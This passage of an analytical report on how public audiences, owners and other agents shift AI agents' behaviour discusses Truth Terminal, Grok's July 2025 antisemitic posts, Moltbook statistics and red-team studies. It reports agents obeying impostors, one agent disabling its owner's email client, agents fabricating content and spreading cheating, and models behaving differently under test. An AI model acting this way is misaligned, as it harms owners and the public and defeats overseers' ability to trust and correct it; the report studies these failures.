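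The experiment still shows that changes to a short text file can make the same model behave very differently in public. It doesn't show that agents make such changes themselves, because Wilson and colleagues denied all thirteen agents write access to SOUL.md. They did so to prevent the kind of personality drift they say Shambaugh documented, though Shambaugh leaves open whether any drift took place.

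### Whether to lock the file

Denying an agent write access to its instructions is the simplest defence, and it may reduce adaptability less than it seems to. Krishnan's support agent with persistent memory became much more efficient than its twin under the same instructions, so an agent can evidently learn a good deal about a job without redefining its own character. However, it can't turn a lesson into a standing rule. If visitors keep misreading its jokes, it can note this, but the instruction to be funny remains until the owner removes it.

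An OpenClaw agent could still acquire new rules if only its identity file, SOUL.md, is locked. It can normally edit AGENTS.md, which the harness loads just as often, and Dabas and colleagues found that models sometimes treat ordinary memories as instructions.

Requiring approval for edits keeps more of the flexibility. The agent proposes a change, which takes effect only if a person accepts it. That person has to compare each proposal with the original file as well as the latest version, since each of the three edits in the invented example would look harmless next to the version before it. They also need to see what prompted the change, because a sensible-looking rule may be a response to one visitor's campaign. This takes time, and an operator who answers "you respond, dont ask me" would probably approve everything.

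An owner could instead let the agent edit the parts of the file that cover its tone and interests, but not the rules on how it treats people. The boundary would sometimes be hard to draw. "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down" look like matters of tone, but either could affect how the agent responds when someone rejects its code.

Limits on actions that can hurt somebody are safer outside the file. If the harness had held every post about a named person until the operator approved it, the attack on Shambaugh could not have been published without the operator seeing it, whether the cause was self-editing, a combative prompt or an unlucky choice of model. The agent could have kept fixing bugs in the meantime. A malicious operator could still have approved the post, but would have had to read it and choose to publish it.

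## What a public audience does to an agent

An owner who approves an agent's posts before they appear also helps shape the agent, because the approved posts become part of its history. Members of the public can affect an agent indirectly as well as by talking to it.

An audience can affect an agent in four ways. The audience's posts become part of the agent's context, and its attention may show the agent what draws replies. People also choose which of the agent's outputs to publish, fund or copy, and some people deliberately test or mislead the agent.

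Several of these can happen at once. Suppose an agent mentions a cryptocurrency once, and a month later it posts about little else. It could be continuing the text that fans send it, or writing more of whatever got replies. Its owner could be picking the posts about money, or a speculator could have planted a false memory. An experimenter could separate these explanations by rerunning the agent from an early snapshot with one thing changed:

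| Route | Change in the rerun | Result that would show the route at work |
|---|---|---|
| Posts become context | Replace the audience's posts with neutral ones of the same length | The new behaviour does not develop |
| Attention shows what draws replies | Keep all the text, but shuffle the counts of likes and views between posts | The agent writes more of whatever the shuffled counts favour |
| People choose what to publish | Publish a random draft each time | The behaviour stays rare |
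| Some people test or mislead the agent | Remove the messages of people who set out to do so | The behaviour disappears, although ordinary messages remain |

A reply is both attention and text, which is why the second test changes only the counts.

An audience's effect on an agent counts as drift only if it lasts in that agent. If people copy the identity files of the most outrageous agents, for example, new agents will be more outrageous on average, but this is not drift because every existing agent behaves as before.

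### When a person picks the posts

Choosing between drafts can have a large effect. In the earlier catchphrase model, the chance that a new message contains the phrase is b + a·f, where f is the fraction of recent messages that contain it. If b = 0.01 and a = 0.5 for a running joke, and the owner publishes whatever the agent writes, the joke settles at 2% of posts.

Now suppose the agent writes four drafts each time, and the owner publishes one with the joke whenever there is one. The joke's share of published posts becomes

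fₙ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − b − a·fₙ)⁴.

The share rises from zero to 4%, 11%, 24% and 43%, passes half in the fifth round and settles at about 92%. By then the joke is also in 47% of the drafts, because the agent has been reading a history full of it. Someone looking only at the late drafts might conclude that the agent had picked up the habit on its own.

These numbers are invented, and few owners have such consistent taste. But an owner who likes surprising posts could change an agent's behaviour a great deal without editing a word.

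### Truth Terminal before it met the public

Truth Terminal is an agent on X whose owner chooses between its drafts. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from New Zealand, built it after Infinite Backrooms, a project in which he left two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talking to each other. Solana's *Slop World* reports that Ayrey had primed one copy with themes such as consciousness and told the other to simulate a computer. The two copies reached ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism in about a third of some 9,000 conversations. This resembles the bliss pattern that Anthropic later reported, although Ayrey's prompts had pushed the models much harder in that direction.

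One conversation produced a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene image that pranksters have tricked people into opening since 1999. According to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025), Ayrey's own goading helped produce the religion's scripture.

Ayrey then fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, training it further on text he chose. Accounts of that text differ. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* describes more than 500 pages from the Backrooms and other writings, while Solana and Walker describe transcripts of Ayrey's own conversations with Claude. Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the text came to perhaps 500 megabytes. That would be roughly 80 million words of plain text, far more than one person could type, so models must have written most of it.

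Ayrey wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude, but a coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which he had made Claude refuse. Solana reports that the model was crude, attention-seeking and fond of the goatse religion as soon as Ayrey turned it on.

Most of Truth Terminal's oddness was therefore present before it had an audience on X, where Walker dates its first post to 17 June 2024. Ayrey thinks that much of the oddness was already in Llama and that his training only brought it out.

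The public may still have affected when the meme appeared. The agent reportedly didn't mention goatse in its posts until 8 July, three weeks after launch, when it replied to a user who had written about "deep shitposts". The user's remark more likely brought out an existing habit than created a new one, because the remark contained nothing about a religion and the model already had one in its training data. Someone who had watched the account since June could still reasonably have called the change drift. Anyone with the original weights could test whether the habit was already there by running the model many times with an empty feed and counting how often goatse comes up.

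### What people did with Truth Terminal

Ayrey built the software that Truth Terminal uses to read its X feed, write responses, browse the web and talk to other models. The agent cannot post without him. Walker reports that when a draft is truly horrible, such as one inciting a riot, Ayrey asks for more drafts, and that he tries to pick the one that best represents what the agent intends. Ayrey described the process a little differently to Agnew, as steering through possible continuations towards "branches of novelty".

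The account is a fair sample of what the model writes if Ayrey picks typical drafts, but typical drafts are rarely novel. If he picks for novelty, the posts are stranger than the model's usual output, and the model then reads them as part of its history. Comparing the posts with a record of the rejected drafts would show which description is closer.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Netscape, was among the agent's first few dozen followers. In July 2024 it posted to him that it needed money for hardware, technical help and a stipend for Ayrey, and he gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Ayrey says that Andreessen first asked him privately whether the agent was really autonomous. Horowitz and Andreessen later called it an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content independently, in *Truth Terminal* (2024). This description leaves out Ayrey's part in choosing the posts.

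The grant may also have changed what the agent could do. According to MDZ, the agent paid Ayrey $1,000 of the money for access to an image generator and then began to post bizarre pictures. If so, the donor's choice led to a new kind of post by giving the agent a new tool, which would be a change to the harness rather than drift.

On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of the agent's goatse posts with a link to a new cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). Ayrey asked the agent several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin and checked the alternative answers, all of which endorsed it. He then approved the post.

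Ayrey's small check was sensible, since a single answer could have been a fluke. But the choice between endorsing and condemning the coin left out the option of ignoring it, which is how most people treat an advertisement from a stranger. The agent was also answering after months of posts about goatse. Its consistent answer shows what it would say in that context, but not that it had wanted a coin beforehand.

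GOAT's market value passed $1 billion within about a month, and by October 2025 it had settled at around $80 million. The newsletter amistrongeryet argued at the time that the episode showed a lot about crypto and very little about AI, because an unrelated person made the coin and people gave the agent its tokens for free. This is a good objection to the claim that the agent got rich by scheming, but it doesn't address how the money and the crowd affected the agent afterwards.

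People made thousands of other coins in the agent's honour, sent it some of them and wrote to it constantly in the hope of a mention. Solana reports that the agent once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce the agent's contact with crypto accounts. The filter is decent evidence that the audience's posts were changing the agent's output, because otherwise Ayrey would have had little reason to add it. It doesn't show that the agent had learned to seek attention from speculators, because an agent that receives thousands of messages about coins is likely to write about coins anyway.

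The crowd also affected Ayrey. He compares the agent to a badly behaved dog and told Walker that the dog was walking him "in a sense", especially once people gave it money and egged it on. Strangers sent Ayrey large amounts of these coins too, so he stood to gain from a rise in the coins' price while he was approving the agent's posts. An audience can change an agent by changing what its owner wants from it, even if the agent never sees the replies.

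By October 2025 the account had nearly 250,000 followers and Ayrey was setting up a non-profit to hold its wallets and intellectual property. He also reported that the agent was behaving more gently. In a forum run by his research lab, Upward Spiral, it had repeatedly offered to give him all its coins. However, the forum's members were selected and talked to it about subjects such as child development, and the lab planned to instil "pro-social" values in models, including Truth Terminal, through further training. Either kinder users or further training could explain the change, but only the influence of the users would be an effect of an audience on a fixed model.

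### Grok in July 2025

Truth Terminal's audience had months to influence it, but Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong in less than a day. X users can tag Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and began to call itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In another thread, it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods. NPR found a TikTok video from 2021 that appears to be the one in the screenshot, and the account Grok tagged seems to have had nothing to do with the woman.

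xAI had recently changed Grok's instructions. Over the 4 July weekend, it added a line to the published version telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. When xAI explained the episode a few days later, it blamed a different change. According to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), an update to the code that feeds the bot had been active for 16 hours. Outdated code in that update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The company added that the underlying language model was not involved.

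xAI then removed and varied parts of the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

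In the notation used earlier, xAI changed the harness, h, which gave users' posts, x, more influence over the reply. Neither had to be enough on its own to produce the antisemitic replies. To measure how much each contributed, an experimenter would run Grok with the old and new instructions on both neutral and hateful threads. Suppose that with the old instructions, 0% of replies were antisemitic on neutral threads and 1% on hateful ones, and that with the new instructions, the figures were 2% and 30%. If the two effects were independent, they would add up to 3%, so the other 27 percentage points would come from the combination.

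xAI's tests covered the instructions, and its statement gives no such rates. Its explanation is still plausible. An instruction to match the tone of a post should produce hateful replies to hateful posts, and models tend to follow the latest message anyway, as Lu and colleagues found. But xAI had an interest in an explanation that cleared its model. PolitiFact's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* cites experts who thought that Grok's training probably played a part too, along with the material it draws on.

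Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, CBS News reports. This fits some of the worst posts, including violent sexual descriptions of a civil rights researcher that several users deliberately got Grok to write, according to CNN. It fits less well with CBS News's report that Grok admitted a claim was wrong and then repeated it, sometimes later in the same conversation. Users may have kept pressing, or Grok may have been continuing its own earlier replies. Grok's answers to the same prompt also varied, so nobody can firmly trace a particular reply to a particular cue, as the AI Incident Database points out.

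The July episode wasn't drift by the definition used here, because the behaviour appeared within hours of xAI changing the instructions, with no gradual build-up caused by the audience. The company says it then removed the code responsible. The episode shows how much the audience's influence can depend on a few lines of text that the audience never sees.

Grok's users could also influence it more slowly, through training. Musk had asked people on X for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok, and the replies included false claims about vaccines and second-hand smoke. If xAI trained a later model on those replies, the audience would have changed the weights, and the new model would need a new baseline.

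### Six agents and twenty testers

In February 2026, the twenty researchers in *Agents of Chaos* played the part of a difficult public. They made ordinary requests of the six agents and also tried to deceive or exhaust them. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which an attempt failed.

In several of the eleven cases, the agents treated people without authority as if they had it. They obeyed non-owners, gave away sensitive information and accepted an impostor as the owner. Other cases involved overloaded systems or loops that used up resources. Some concerned the agents' dealings with one another. In one case, agents reflected the values of the company that made their model, which isn't an audience effect.

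The disproportionate reaction began with a harmless-sounding request to keep a secret, a made-up password that did not belong to the agent's owner. The agent, Ash, agreed, but later revealed that a secret existed. The person who had confided in it then pressed it to delete the email involved. Ash had no tool for deleting the email, so after asking for confirmation, it disabled its own email client without properly checking whether the information was gone. Its owner lost a working email system as a result.

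Ash gave far more weight to the interests of the person it was talking to than to those of its absent owner. The latest message carried similar extra weight in the experiments on character and safeguarding. Here, though, the effect outlasted the conversation, because Ash would still have had no email even if its manner had returned to normal a minute later.

Some loops started without a hostile tester. Shapira and colleagues told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. They first asked it to devise its own way of keeping track and finally limited it to unread messages. To an outsider, an agent that repeatedly answers the same person might look manipulated.

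In the five failed attempts, the agents identified a policy violation in a message sent to all of them, refused to help fake the sender of an email, and refused to alter data files directly. They also rejected a social engineering attempt, and some exchanged information about a suspicious request to look at their configuration.

These cases only partly resemble public deployment. The Discord servers were private, people started most of the agents' actions, and the testers were AI researchers whose job was to find faults. Shapira and colleagues had ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly, and had placed no restrictions on the agents' tools. An agent with fewer tools could be just as easy to deceive but do much less damage.

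Shapira and colleagues picked representative cases and did not set out to estimate rates, so their eleven failures and five successes do not imply a 69% failure rate. A manipulation that worked even once can still matter a great deal for a public agent, because the agent faces so many attempts. If a manipulation works once in 1,000 tries, testers who make 200 tries have an 18% chance of seeing it work, while an agent that meets 5,000 tries in public has a 99% chance of failing at least once. These figures hold only if tries are independent. Real attackers copy what worked before, so once one person succeeds, others may quickly follow.

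Most of these failures say little about drift, because nobody put the same requests to the agents at launch and again at the end.

### Which routes have good support

The evidence is strongest that an audience affects an agent through the posts that enter its context. xAI traced a public failure partly to such posts, and controlled experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues show that what people write can change a model's character and stated opinions. How long these changes last in public is much less certain. Grok's antisemitic posts did not depend on a long build-up, and Ayrey's filter suggests only that the pressure on Truth Terminal continued as long as the messages kept arriving.

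*Agents of Chaos* shows that people can deliberately mislead some agents. We don't know how often this happens, or how many of the effects would last if the subject changed or the agent's history were cleared.

Ayrey had to approve every post by Truth Terminal, so his choices determined what the public saw. Those choices plausibly also fed back into the agent's character, as in the example with four drafts, but nobody has measured this. Money had a clearer effect on the people around the agent, who made coins, sent gifts and learned what to write to it.

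These cases give little support to the plausible idea that an agent learns from attention. Tay's worst posts can be explained without it, since many of them repeated users' words on command. Andon's radio agents could look up their listener numbers but had hardly any listeners to learn from. xAI instructed Grok to be engaging, so Grok could try to please an audience without seeing how the audience responded. A model also learns during training what sort of post tends to go viral.

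If an agent becomes more provocative as its following grows, that is weak evidence that the attention caused the change. The provocation may have attracted the followers, or the larger following may have sent it more provocative messages. An owner could learn more by running two copies on the same feed, hiding the like and follower counts from one, and comparing their drafts after a month. If the drafts were equally provocative, the agent could have become that provocative without seeing the counts.

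## What happens when agents mostly meet other agents

Moltbook is a forum where officially only AI agents may post, comment and vote, while people watch. Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and Meta bought it that March. It is the largest public test of whether agents change one another, but the results are hard to interpret because outsiders cannot see the agents' memories or instructions, and people wrote or prompted an unknown share of the posts.

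### How an agent uses Moltbook

To put an agent on Moltbook, its owner first has it install a skill, a text file of instructions for a particular job. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then registers itself, and the owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. The skill includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat. At each check, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, which usually means reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Agents can also vote posts up or down, follow one another and form communities called submolts.

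Because the checklist comes from the server, Moltbook can change how thousands of agents behave without their owners doing anything. Such a change can easily look like drift in the data. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the site's instruction files in 40 days. On 8 February, the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, a new checklist included the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%.

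Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out explicit steps and ignore general advice, but the evidence is mixed. The new checklist also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed and to answer activity on their own posts first. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and agents took part in their own threads no more often than before. However, there were only four days of data after the change.

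### Why claims of religions and revolts spread

In Moltbook's first days, one post announced a "Church of Molt" with 63 seats for prophets, and its followers were called "Crustafarians". Other posts declared humanity obsolete or proposed a secret language. Screenshots spread quickly on other networks. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and a cryptocurrency named after the site rose by more than 1,800% in a day.

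A screenshot of a post doesn't show the prompt behind it. An owner could tell an agent exactly what to write, and for a while an exposed database let anyone post from any account without an agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Models are also trained on plenty of science fiction about machines that wake up and rebel, so some agents may have written such posts with very little prompting.

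The security company Wiz reported, based on the database, that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or about 88 agents per person. The site did not limit registrations, so a short script could create thousands of accounts. Most accounts apparently never posted. Li's collection from the first two weeks contains only 55,932 authors.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found a very different pattern of ownership. All but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles had exactly one agent. Wiz counted registrations around the start of February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues counted profiles with a linked X account up to 9 March, after many more agents had joined. One person can also own several X accounts, and 71% of the accounts linked to agents had a default picture and no description.

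For the same reason, the count of X accounts can't rule out coordinated groups of agents, although Zerhoudi and colleagues think it does. Li found that four accounts had written roughly a third of the comments collected by then, and had posted almost all of theirs on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

### Separating people from schedules

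Li tried to tell prompted posts from autonomous ones by their timing. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should do so at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the average time between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. Li treats an account as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it is above 1.

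Of the accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. Shambaugh's figure for people posing as agents, cited earlier, apparently comes from this result. The 54.8% is a share of accounts, not activity, and it excludes the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times. An irregular account could also belong to a real agent that someone sometimes prompts.

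Li checked the method using the shutdown that followed the security breach on 31 January. Moltbook reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that people were running the irregular accounts.

The shutdown alone could have produced this result. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, but one of its 20 intervals is the 44-hour shutdown. Its average interval is 6 hours, with a standard deviation of about 8.7 hours and a CoV of 1.45. Unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown, this otherwise regular agent is classified as human-influenced. Many of the accounts that came back at once had probably been active before the shutdown too. The site also changed its recommended interval from four hours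 to 30 minutes on 5 February, which would make agents that followed the recommendation look irregular as well.

Li's dates are also inconsistent. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end are about 68 hours apart. A restart on 2 February, a day earlier than stated, would fit the 44 hours. It would also fit the daily counts in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which have no entry for 1 February but nearly 20,000 agents in the comment network on 2 February. If the restart was on 2 February, Li's comparison puts some activity on the wrong side of the restart. Li also says in one place that human-run agents returned first and in another that the scheduled agents did.

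Irregular timing doesn't necessarily mean that a person is involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, but they typically acted again within four minutes, and the busiest one performed 58,995 actions. A person typing would not keep up that level of activity, so these accounts were probably running scripts in bursts.

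Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the accounts that started them had a usable timing record. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous and themes start at random, there is a 51% chance that none of the four would be autonomous. Li also points out that posts against humanity fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after the restart, as one would expect if people had been promoting them. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions, also became about four times rarer.

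So there is good reason to distrust the viral screenshots, but posting rhythm can't establish how much of Moltbook was written by people. This uncertainty affects every study of change on the site. If an agent suddenly starts to preach, it may have drifted, or its owner may have told it to preach. Researchers can avoid the problem by running their own agents, as in the experiment with thirteen agents described earlier, but then they have a much smaller sample.

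### Whether votes change what agents post

Two studies disagree about whether agents respond to social reward. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) find that agents move away from their stated personas after a popular post, whereas Li and colleagues (the group of three, not the group behind the timing study) find no response to votes. Both studies use the same program to turn texts into embeddings, so that does not explain the disagreement, but they differ in nearly every other respect.

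| | Feng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 27 January to 28 February | Launch to 8 February |
| Full dataset | 1,044,201 posts by 148,335 agents | 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors |
| Mass-produced posts | 57.2% of all posts create units of a cryptocurrency | Posts repeated more than 1,000 times removed |
| What they measure | How closely an agent's posts match its profile before and after its most upvoted post | Whether an agent's next ten posts move towards its high-scoring posts and away from its low-scoring ones |
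| Compared with | No baseline | The same posts with their scores shuffled |
| Result | 71% of 9,214 agents match their profile less afterwards | No difference from shuffled scores |

The period studied probably matters most. On 9 February, the day after the second study ends, agents posted 356,389 short coded messages to create, or "mint", units of a cryptocurrency. These made up 96% of that day's posts. Such messages resemble almost no agent's profile, so an agent that chatted in early February and minted later would seem to have abandoned its persona. Feng and colleagues don't mention removing these messages from their comparison.

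The match between posts and profiles was also falling over time. Among agents active for at least a week, Feng and colleagues' running average fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. So splitting an agent's history at almost any date would tend to give a lower figure for the second part, whether or not the agent received a reward in between.

Feng and colleagues also report that popular agents publish more after their most upvoted post. Some of this should happen even if votes have no effect, because popular agents tend to have more posts. If the top post falls at random among an agent's n posts, the average share that comes after it is (n − 1)/2n, or 25% for an agent with two posts and 45% for one with ten. The share reached about 60% for the most popular agents, which chance alone wouldn't explain. But the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% after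 5 February, so early posts had a better chance of attracting attention, and an agent's top post would tend to come early, leaving more posts after it.

Li and colleagues' comparison with shuffled scores is more convincing, but it may be a weak test. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 54% of posts had no upvotes, so the "high-scoring" posts in a group of ten were often tied with the others. Agents' checklists also did not tell them to check replies to their own posts until about 1 March, so many agents may never have seen how their posts did. If so, their indifference to votes shows little about how they would react to seeing them.

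Neither study shows how reward affects an agent that notices it. A better test would match each agent that had a popular post with a similar agent that posted on the same day and received no votes, leave out the minting messages, and check which agents had read their scores.

### Whether agents become more alike

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents influence one another directly. They took the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post and the 20 it wrote afterwards, and measured how closely each set resembled that post. If agents pick up ideas from the posts they comment on, the later set should resemble the post more. On average it didn't, and the result was much the same when they compared both sets with random posts from the same day instead.

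Among agents with at least ten posts, the first and second halves of each agent's history differed modestly and in no common direction. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it. That average soon became almost constant from day to day, but individual posts stayed diverse.

These results make a large shift in subject matter unlikely, at least among frequent posters in the first twelve days. They are weaker evidence about manner, because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. An agent could become ruder about the same subjects without the embeddings of its posts changing much. A single comment is also a small part of what an agent reads, so it could have a real effect on the next 20 posts that is too small to detect.

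Evidence is mixed on whether agents in the same community settle into common habits. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 subjects and examined 863 communities of reasonable size over 40 days. Nearly every subject appeared in 92.5% of them, and only 12 had a clear focus. Posts in the chess community covered a wide range of subjects but not chess. But Feng and colleagues found recurring kinds of post in 130 of 189 larger communities, which they interpret as shared norms.

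The disagreement here comes from what was measured. A community can have one very recognisable type of post and still cover a wide range of subjects. Recurring posts also don't show that agents learned a norm from one another, since a script or a shared instruction would produce them too.

Some evidence suggests that agents influence each other within a thread. When a post was hostile to another agent, 13.7% of the comments that followed were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. The subject of the post may explain part of this difference. The result fits the earlier experiments on the influence of the latest message, but it does not show that an agent is still hostile the next day.

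### Conversations that end after one reply

Brief conversations may be one reason agents on Moltbook have so little lasting influence on each other. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) examines 223,317 comments from Moltbook's first week. Most never received a direct reply, and when a reply came, it typically arrived within seconds. Discussions on Reddit, the human forum that Moltbook imitates, were much deeper and lasted longer.

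Eziz splits the chance that a comment gets a reply within some period h into two parts:

q = π · φ,

where π is the chance that it gets a reply at all and φ is the share of replies that arrive within h. If replies come in seconds, φ is already close to 1 for a period of an hour, so faster agents would hardly lengthen conversations. More frequent replies would. As a rough approximation, the chance that a thread reaches depth K is q raised to the power K − 1. With an invented q of 10%, one thread in 1,000 reaches depth 4. Doubling q would make such threads eight times as common.

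Zerhoudi and colleagues found the same pattern in a longer record, which covers 40 days. No comment received a reply in 85.6% of the threads with comments, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. The paired copies of Claude that drifted into "spiritual bliss" often took thirty turns to do so, and hardly any pair of agents on Moltbook talks for that long. Most agents don't stay long, either. Of those with at least five actions, 93% took none in the last two days of the record.

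*The Moltbook Illusion* claims that agents talking to each other have a built-in tendency to forget how the conversation began. Its evidence is that messages get shorter. In threads started by irregular accounts, the average length fell from 119 words in the post to 65 in the first layer of comments and 16 in the next. In threads started by regular accounts, it went from 67 to 68 to 38. Li fits a steady exponential decline to both, but the fitted rate for regular accounts predicts about 25 words in the first layer, not 68. Word counts also can't show whether agents forget an idea, because a short reply can carry on an idea from a long post.

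What an agent saves after it leaves Moltbook probably matters more for drift. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no memory between sessions, while Li and colleagues say they do. OpenClaw agents can keep notes, but the public data don't show which agents wrote down anything they read on Moltbook.

### When agents share a task

Agents can influence each other much more strongly in a closed group. In 2026, Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on mathematics, and cheating spread among them. The agents shared a goal and a record of their work, and they were rewarded for success. Each of these could help a habit spread.

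Suppose r agents read each example of a trick and a share m of them adopt it, so each user of the trick produces r·m new users. If m is 3% and all 99 other agents read a shared record, one cheat leads to about three more, who lead to about nine, until few honest agents are left. If only ten agents read each example, as might happen in a busy feed, one cheat leads to 0.3 others on average and the trick dies out. These figures are invented, but they show why the same small tendency to copy can have very different results depending on how many agents read each example.

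A shared record raises r and keeps old examples visible. A shared goal raises m, because a shortcut that works for one agent is useful to all the others, whereas a post about consciousness gives its readers nothing specific to do. A reward raises m further if agents can see which methods succeed. Moltbook had votes, but agents had no obvious use for them, and many probably didn't look at them.

The wave of minting on 9 February is an exception. Any agent could copy the minting message word for word and might profit from doing so, and within a day the message had taken over the site. This looks a lot like the conditions in the closed group. However, owners had the same financial motive and could have told their agents to mint, so the wave doesn't show that agents copied one another.

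Cheating in a closed group may also spread without much copying. If many agents use the same model, face the same problem and gain from the same shortcut, they may discover it independently. To test this, an experimenter could rerun the group with the shared record hidden. If cheating were just as common, the task and the reward would be enough to explain it. If it stayed rare, the agents were probably learning it from each other. Moving some of the agents that cheated to a new group with an empty record would then show whether they kept cheating without examples around them.

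## How public deployment differs from controlled testing

In a controlled test, researchers can rerun an agent with the shared record hidden to see whether that record caused a change in its behaviour. Observers of a public agent rarely know what caused a change. But public agents meet conditions that few experiments reproduce, and some behaviour may appear only under them.

### What tests leave out

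Most tests are short. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) gives a rough comparison of several agent benchmarks, in which most take between 10 and 175 turns and the longest take about 2,000. An OpenClaw agent that did nothing but answer its half-hourly heartbeat would pass 2,000 turns in six weeks.

Many tests also start with an empty memory, whereas a public agent may carry months of notes, some of them wrong.

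A scripted partner sends the same messages whatever the agent does, but people adapt. If one trick fails, they try another, and when one works, they tell their friends. They can also get bored and leave. The pressure on an agent may therefore change even if the agent stays the same.

In public deployment, an agent's actions have consequences that affect its later work. An agent that gives away its shop's stock has less money the following week, and a customer it has cheated may warn others. A simulation includes such effects only if its designers think of them.

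Owners also change public agents while the agents are running, often because they are doing badly. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm lost about $6,000, before fixed costs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it. Gemini had told a customer how to claim a 99% discount, with no check that the discount existed. Andon then switched to GPT-5.5, and the losses stopped growing. Petersson, the company's co-founder, warns that the two models worked under different conditions, because Gemini faced unusual demand after the opening publicity. Chance may also have helped, because an ordinary month tends to follow an unusually bad one whether or not anyone changes the model.

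The last difference is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

### Behaviour too rare for a test

Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 messages. The chance that a test of 300 messages misses it is

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97,

or 97%. In public, an agent that sends 500 messages a day will do it about every 20 days, and there is a 95% chance that it will have happened at least once within 60 days. A test would need about 30,000 messages to have the same chance of finding it. Similarly, 300 messages without a failure rule out only rates above about 1%, and a rate of 1% would mean five failures a day.

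A small sample can miss rare behaviour. AI Village, a project in which models from several companies work on their own computers and talk in a group chat, reviewed 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning from 2025. It found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, about one in 1,700 summaries. If the cases were spread evenly, someone who read 300 summaries would have had an 84% chance of finding none.

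This arithmetic assumes that every message carries the same risk, but drift changes that risk over time. Many short tests can't replace a long one if a behaviour depends on what has built up over earlier messages. Suppose a behaviour never occurs in an agent's first 1,000 messages and then occurs in one message out of 100. A laboratory could run a thousand tests of 300 messages each and never see it, while the public would almost certainly see it on the third day.

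Testers do have the big advantage of being able to choose the situation. Suppose the harmful behaviour occurs in one message out of 10,000 overall, but only when someone impersonates the owner, which happens in one message out of 1,000. The agent then fails in 10% of impersonation attempts, so 30 trials of impersonation would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem, if somebody thought to test for it.

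### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, the company behind the radio stations, built Vending-Bench to test whether a model could keep a very simple business going. The agent emails suppliers, sets prices, restocks a vending machine and collects the cash, while software simulates the suppliers and customers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model in the newer version operates the business for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs.

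A simulation can create problems of its own. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, Andon's founders describe an early run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its business. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging the agent $2 a day for the machine's location. The agent reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime. Nobody had programmed a reply from the FBI, and the agent's messages became more and more frantic. A real landlord would probably have answered the agent, which might have resolved the problem.

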